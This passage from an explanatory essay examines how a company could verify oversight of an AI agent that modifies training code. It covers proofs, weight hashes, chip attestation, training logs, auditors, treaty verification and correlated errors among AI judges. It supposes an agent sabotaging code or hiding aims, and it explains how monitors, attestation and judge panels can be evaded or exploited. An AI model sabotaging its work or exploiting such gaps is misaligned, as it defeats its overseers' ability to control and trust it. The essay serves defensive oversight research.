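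AI can make the review easier, for example by finding cases in which two possible specifications disagree. For the pump, the specifications might be "never below 70" and "never below 70 for more than 15 minutes". The AI could show the doctor a patient who dips to 68 for five minutes and ask whether that is acceptable. The doctor can answer without reading any logic. But the AI chooses which cases to show, so the company should also draw some at random or get them from an unrelated model.

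The number of reviewers may be the tightest limit. OpenAI's release contained roughly 325 papers with Lean code, and one result occupied five experts for weeks. Ammann hopes that better tools will let a small team audit the work of a far larger number of AI agents, but she acknowledges that how much those agents can help people still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

In the running example, Agent 5 says that its change only loads data faster, so the company can demand a proof that the old and new code produce the same records in the same order from any dataset. The old code serves as the specification, so nobody has to define sabotage. If a line skipped record 48,112, the proof would fail regardless of what Agent 5 intended or how tired the engineer was. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar proof for AI systems that translate programs from one language to another.

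The company would still rely on the proof checker, a formal description of the programming language, and the old code. It would also need to prove that the new code does nothing else, such as opening a network connection. If Agent 5 proposed a new training method instead, the old behavior could not serve as the specification. To prove that the next model will still refuse dangerous requests, the company would need a world model of training itself, which nobody yet knows how to write.

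## Which people, machines and records does every proposal rely on?

A proof about Agent 5's new training code doesn't help if the company runs different code. Likewise, if engineers test one version of Agent 5 and a colleague deploys another, the debates, Agent 4's reviews, the interpretability audit and the red team's results are all evidence about the wrong model. A proof about the software around a model is a partial exception if it holds for any model, but the company still has to run that software. Every proposal also needs someone to report the results truthfully and someone with authority to act on them.

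### Identifying a model by its hash

Engineers can check whether two copies of a model are the same by comparing cryptographic hashes of their weights. A hash is often only 256 bits long, but changing a single parameter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If auditors record the hash of the weights they examined and the deployed weights have that hash, the deployed weights are the ones they examined.

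A match covers only what went into the hash. The same weights can behave differently with new instructions, an extra tool or a looser filter, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls configuration drift. The company therefore has to hash those settings too. A check made too early during loading can also miss a later change to the weights, such as compression to save memory, as *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out.

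A dishonest operator could report the hash of the audited weights while running different ones, so outsiders need evidence from the machine itself of which weights it is running.

### How a chip attests to what it runs

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. The hardware encrypts its memory and restricts access to it, with the aim that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs there. The chip can also attest to the software it loaded, which takes four steps:

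1. As the environment starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software and adds the hash to a register, a small protected store on the chip.
2. The person checking sends a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
3. The chip signs the register's value and the random number with a secret key tied to that chip.
4. The checker confirms the signature with the chip maker's certificate and compares the register's value with the one that the approved software should produce.

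The register is updated by the rule

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component),

so its final value depends on every component and on their order.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to tie a test result to a particular model. The developer loads encrypted weights into a trusted execution environment and the auditor loads an encrypted test, so neither sees what the other loaded. The environment runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the weights, the test code and the test data. This statement goes into a public log. When people later use the model, another environment hashes the weights it received and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the log.

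Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics chip, and was about a hundred times slower. They expect a version on newer graphics chips to add far less cost.

They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. A signed statement can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, so a developer that audits the compressed model and deploys the full one is relying on their being similar. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full one 58.9%, although other settings also differed.

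Attestation leaves a long list of trusted parts, most of which Gloria Z describes:

| Trusted part | How its failure could break the claim |
|---|---|
| Chip maker's keys | Whoever holds them can sign false reports without having the chip |
| Chip design and manufacture | A hidden flaw makes the chip report the wrong software |
| Firmware | An attacker who controls it can switch off the protection |
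| Physical security | Someone with access to the machine extracts its keys |
| Choice of what to measure | A setting outside the measurement turns off a safeguard |
| Approved software | It contains a bug or a back door |

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of such hardware, using physical access or software running on the same machine. A monitor added to the chip still depends on the chip's maker. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a monitor built into AI chips, acknowledges that a flaw planted during design or manufacture could bypass any monitor on the chip.

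Attestation can mislead even when the hardware works. Gloria Z considers gaps in what the chip measures "perhaps the most likely failure mode", and reports that they were a major concern when the security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's design. If the chip doesn't measure the setting that turns on Agent 5's monitor, an operator can switch the monitor off and still produce a valid report.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result more likely to be noticed, but it also puts the secret weights in more places, and breaking any one environment is enough to leak them.

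Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use these environments to process AI requests privately, which gives companies a commercial reason to improve them. NVIDIA's H100, a graphics chip for data centers, can attest to its own firmware, but the largest models run across many chips at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concluded that the technology was better suited to limited checks on a single graphics chip than to attesting to a full frontier training run. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial on H100s with Anthropic and AISI, but it involved only small systems not in commercial use.

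### Records of training

A hash shows whether weights have changed since someone computed it, but not how they were produced. To show that, the company needs records of the data, code and computing time used in training. Debate relies on such records to show that training followed the rules, and ARC's plan would use a record of training to estimate a model's failures.

A log can use the same rule as the chip's register. Each new entry includes a hash of the previous one, so anyone who changes an old entry also changes every later hash. If outsiders keep a copy of the latest hash, the company can't change the history without being noticed, but it can still write a false entry or leave something out.

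Random checks can catch false entries if there are many of them. If one entry in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks will find at least one false entry about 96% of the time. If there is only one false entry among a million, which may be enough to hide a back door, the same number of checks has about a 0.3% chance of finding it.

Omissions are harder to find, because an operator can run an approved program in one protected environment and start a second, unreported one on the same machine. Gloria Z imagines a data center with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which 1% go unreported. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, the hidden work would reach one proposed treaty's strict limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than four months. To notice this, auditors have to compare the declared work with other evidence, such as the data center's power use.

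Agent 5 works on the training code. If that code also writes the log, a change that discards refusal examples could make the log show that they were used. The company should keep the logging software where the agent can't edit it, and have it record what the training program actually reads. Auditors also need to know that the running program came from the source code they reviewed, which is the problem Thompson described. If the build gives identical output every time, they can compile the source themselves and compare the result with the running program, but many builds don't.

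### The people inside the company

Attested results are hard to forge, but a developer can still rerun a test and report only the passes. If a flawed model passes a randomized test 10% of the time, a developer who runs the test 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one pass with a genuine signature to show managers. To prevent this, the company can require developers to register each test and its criteria in advance and to record every run.

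Security staff protect the weights, the signing keys and the logs, and some of them can probably alter all three. If someone steals the weights, the stolen copy runs without the company's monitors, so any claim that depends on them fails for that copy. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. They warn that a company may guard its public product well but leave its weights or internal code more exposed.

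Managers decide what happens after a bad result. AI control can automate some of this, since a monitor can block a change, and guaranteed-safe AI would add hardware that won't run unproved programs. But people still choose the thresholds, grant exceptions and have the power to turn these mechanisms off. A policy to delay release after a failed test is therefore weak evidence that managers would delay if a competitor were about to launch. Past decisions are better evidence, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine records of those decisions and interview the staff involved.

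### What an outside auditor removes and adds

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord calls for four layers of oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*): internal controls monitor the models, an internal team checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems.

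The accord had no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
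| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for the controls' minimum standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the auditor will "monitor model safety", which is a broader task than assessing a company's controls. Those controls could all work as designed and still miss a dangerous model.

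How much an auditor can remove from the trusted base depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and state what the auditor still has to assume at each. The costs and dates are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels depended on prompt investment.

| Level | What the auditor still assumes | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
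| 1, limited | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Nobody has an unknown way around the checks or the cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

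An audit at the first level can reveal an obvious failure, but it removes little from the base because it still relies on the company's word. At the second level, auditors rerun some of the company's tests and check that the audited model matches the deployed one. A developer who altered one of those results would also have to keep the auditor from noticing. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, which could gain from more auditing, but their list of assumptions is useful even to readers who reject the recommendation.

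We also have to trust the auditor. An auditor needs enough skill to recognize a problem, good enough security to protect the weights and other secrets, and the willingness to give a client bad news. Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors, and an auditor may expect a favorable verdict to bring more work even if the fee doesn't depend on it. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to find other ways to pay for audits, and they propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. We would have to trust that body too, but it would not depend on any one AI company's business.

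For the change to the training code, an auditor would probably be most useful planting flaws that the company's own red team doesn't know about and seeing whether the reviewers catch them. The company would then rely less on its red team's ability to think of flaws, though it would still rely on the auditor's.

### Verification between rival states

A company and its auditor can usually agree to rely on the same chip maker, but rival states may not, because either could suspect the other of having put a back door in the hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would put special verification hardware in data centers and send sensitive computations to a separate facility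 that both sides have inspected.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in AI chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could use these human sources soonest, but they depend on how loyal the people involved are and how well those people lie. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical measures until much more research is done.

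A design by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, avoids any processor that both sides must trust. All traffic between a data center and the outside world passes through a gateway, which works as follows:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each message's technical header that could hide information, and sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals nothing.
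2. It hashes the contents and gives the inspecting state only the hashes.
3. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fiber without any computation, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends.
4. The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which can repeat the computation without showing the data to the inspectors.

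The first step needs random numbers that neither side controls. Each side picks a number and commits to it by sending the other side a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If one side picked 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side chose at random, the other can't steer the result.

Each state then relies on its own processors, and both rely on the splitters, the hash function, the secure facility and physical inspections. The inspections have to rule out every other way to send data, including hidden radios and signals through the power lines. Nobody has yet built the full device, and the design has a large leak. AI models' outputs are not perfectly repeatable, so an operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens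 a second could leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

which is enough to smuggle out a model of one terabyte in under three days. Making the outputs exactly repeatable would close most of this gap. The gateway also can't prevent a secret computation inside the data center, only make it harder to get the results out.

If the hashes don't match, someone still has to respond. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an international agreement needs rules, technical checks, and an institution to resolve disputes and punish violations. A state might refuse to hand over the data behind a hash. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation, so that inspectors would not have to prove what the missing data contained.

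## Do several imperfect checks reduce what must be trusted?

Every proposal relies on parts that can fail, so a company might use several proposals at once and expect one to catch what another misses. Safety engineers call this defense in depth. Whether this reduces what the company has to trust depends on how the company combines the checks and how often they fail together.

### Any, most or all

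Suppose the monitor, the engineer and an outside auditor each review every change Agent 5 makes. If any of them can block a change, a flaw gets in only when all three miss it. Under a majority vote, a flaw gets in when at least two miss it. If one approval is enough, a flaw gets in when any one of them misses it, so the company has to trust all three.

The counting procedure can handle these rules if its list can include requirements as well as parts. When any of three reviewers can block a change, no single reviewer's failure breaks the claim, so the list includes "at least one of the three reviewers works" instead of each reviewer separately. In general, if a claim holds as long as at least *k* of *n* checks work, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 failures to break the claim.

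The repository stays on the list by itself because it has to enforce the reviewers' decision under every rule. Many checks, such as an interpretability audit, also have several parts that must all work. A second check therefore makes the list longer, but the company needs less from each part on it.

Giving every reviewer a veto also blocks more good changes. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good changes, independently of the others, the three together reject 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

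### What happens when errors coincide

Three independent judges who are each wrong 10% of the time produce a wrong majority in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of cases. If they are always wrong together, the rate stays at 10%. The correlation *r* between two judges' errors is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The table applies this to reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws. For *r* = 0.8, it assumes that the three share a single verdict in 80% of cases and judge independently in the rest.

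| Rule | Reviewers that must work | Flaws that get in, *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer can block | At least 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 8.0% | 10% |
| The majority decides | At least 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 8.6% | 10% |
| One approval is enough | All 3 | 27.1% | 13.4% | 10% |

The veto is the safest rule in every column except the last, but correlation weakens it the most. At *r* = 0.8, it lets in 80 times as many flaws as it would with independent reviewers.

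Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, use a general formula for panels. If *K* judges each have error rate *e*, the share of them who are wrong varies from question to question with variance

(1/*K*) × *e*(1 − *e*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*].

A small variance means the share stays close to *e* and rarely reaches one half, where the majority goes wrong. For a single judge with *e* = 0.1, the variance is 0.09. Three judges bring it down to 0.03 if *r* = 0, but only to 0.078 if *r* = 0.8. At *r* = 0.8, adding more judges hardly helps, because the variance cannot fall below 0.072.

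The same formula gives a panel's effective number of votes, *K*/[1 + (*K* − 1)*r*]. Three judges with *r* = 0.8 are equivalent to 1.15 independent ones, and adding more such judges can never raise that number above 1/*r* = 1.25. The effective number of votes measures how much independent information a panel contains, but doesn't by itself predict how often the majority will be right.

### Programs written separately

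Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone used AI judges. In multi-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Predictions of the method's reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

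Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it, and then ran on a million random cases. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases.

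Some of the shared mistakes concerned geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Programmers from different universities still made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson warned that the result came from one fairly small problem and did not show that the method never works. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment anyway, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

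In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, varying the agent software, the model and the programming language. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many contained the same mistake, calculating the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

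Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but whenever two programs in a group made the circle mistake, they outvoted the third.

A company can't easily establish independence by testing, either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. A few hundred planted flaws can show that each of three reviewers misses about 10%, but multiplying those rates to get a combined miss rate of one in 1,000 assumes that their misses are independent. To confirm the combined rate directly, the company would need to plant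 about 3,000 flaws and find that none got past all three reviewers.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

More accurate models seem to make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. After subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, they found that similarity rose with accuracy. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

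*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

Later tests also found correlated errors, although the strength of the correlation depends on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

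*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Together, they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine models agreed unanimously, they were right only 91% of the time. However, the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed on many items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

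Panels often do no better than their best member:

| Panel and task | Majority of the panel | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Laddha and colleagues: three judges, checking answers | 89.61% | 89.55% |
| Kohli: nine judges, first set of sentences | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli: nine judges, second set of sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| *Colombian Law*: 15 models, legal questions | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The gain of 0.06 percentage points in the first row comes from Laddha and colleagues' June 2026 study of small open models that were given a reference answer. The gain is smaller than the study's margin of error, and the panel was the best of ten they tried. Two of its three models were versions of Phi-4, so the result is weak evidence about more varied panels. The last row comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right,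 but a majority vote could not identify which one.

A company also doesn't know in advance which model will be best at a new task. A panel protects it from relying on a bad one alone, much as voting protected against the worst of the 48 programs.

### When someone looks for the gap

All these correlations come from ordinary questions, but a hostile agent chooses what the reviewers see. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of flaw, each of three reviewers misses 100 kinds, and only one kind gets past all three. If flaws are chosen at random, all three reviewers fail together 0.1% of the time, the same rate as for independent reviewers. But an agent that knows which kind they all miss can use it every time, so a low correlation in tests is weak protection against an adversary.

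The agent still has to find that blind spot. It could practice on models it has access to, and because models are similar, what fools one is more likely to fool the others. The company can make the search riskier by withdrawing the agent the first time anyone catches it.

An attack can even make the judges look more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation across the panel can fall while the majority's decisions get worse. Their experiments had no adversary, but an agent that chose flaws that three similar judges on a panel of five would miss would produce this pattern and win the vote. If any judge could block the change, the agent would have to fool the other two as well.

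### Which differences help?

Using models from different developers is the easiest remedy. It helps against hidden traits that spread within one model family but does little about ordinary mistakes. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different developers and at 0.40 among three Google models. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies.

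Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation much more. It was only 0.07 between the leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, less often than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). On a second dataset, about safety, the leading models were much less accurate and the mixed panel did best.

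Training on different data might help, but none of these studies tested it separately. It also wouldn't prevent mistakes caused by a shared specification. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguous rule about angles, which programmers could misread regardless of their training.

A model's mistakes overlap less with people's than with another model's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. Choosing the correct judgment whenever either the group or Sonnet had it would have given 78.0%, but the methods Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between them did slightly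 worse on average than the better of the two alone.

A company that lets either reviewer block a change avoids this problem because it doesn't have to decide which reviewer is right, but it does have to keep their judgments separate. On questions that Sonnet had answered wrongly, people's accuracy was 20.6% when they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, compared with 36.7% without help. The comparison wasn't controlled, but it is a good reason to have the engineer record a verdict before seeing the monitor's.

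Checks of different kinds should share the fewest weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven safety methods against seven conditions that could defeat them. They found debate largely complementary to representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal activity. In their analysis, debate could fail if the debaters collude, but this would not affect representation engineering. Deception that arises early in training could defeat representation engineering, but a successful debate would expose it. Both methods could fail if a model behaves well in training and differently elsewhere.

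Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments. It is probably too favorable to debate, which still lacks an exploration guarantee. Even so, it is a better argument for pairing a debate with an audit of the model's internals than for adding a second debate.

### Parts that two proposals share

Dung and Mai did not cover AI control or guaranteed-safe AI. The table below covers all ten pairs of the five proposals, and its entries are inferred from how each proposal works. It leaves out the people, machines and records that every proposal relies on.

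| Pair | Shared part whose failure could defeat both | Can the company separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and recursive oversight | People's judgments on the smallest questions | Only partly, by using different people |
| Debate and interpretability audit | The tool, if it also supplies the exploration guarantee | Yes, with another source for the guarantee |
| Debate and AI control | The assumption that training brings out the agent's full ability | No |
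| Debate and guaranteed-safe AI | The judge, if a debate decides whether the specification is adequate | Yes, if other people review the specification |
| Recursive oversight and interpretability audit | Agent 4, if it also investigates Agent 5's internals | Yes, with an unrelated auditor |
| Recursive oversight and AI control | Agent 4, if it is also the monitor | Yes, with a monitor too weak to scheme |
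| Recursive oversight and guaranteed-safe AI | Agent 4, if it writes or reviews the specification | Yes, if people can review it themselves |
| Interpretability audit and AI control | The assumption that the agent doesn't recognize tests and change its behavior | Only partly, by testing during real work |
| Interpretability audit and guaranteed-safe AI | The tool, if the specification refers to the agent's beliefs | Yes, with a specification about effects |
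| AI control and guaranteed-safe AI | The boundary that keeps the agent from acting without approval | No |

In six of the ten pairs, the overlap comes from giving one model, tool or group of people two jobs. A company may be tempted to give Agent 4 several jobs because it is cheap and already knows the code. But if Agent 4 has a hidden aim and serves as overseer, monitor and auditor, the three checks protect no better than one.

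To check the change that loads data faster, the company could combine an engineer's review with a proof that the old and new code produce the same records. The engineer might miss a flaw because they are tired, and the proof might miss it because the formal description of the programming language contains a mistake, but neither problem makes the other more likely. Since either check can block the change, a flaw that alters the records has to get past both, provided that the engineer still reads the code after hearing that the proof succeeded.
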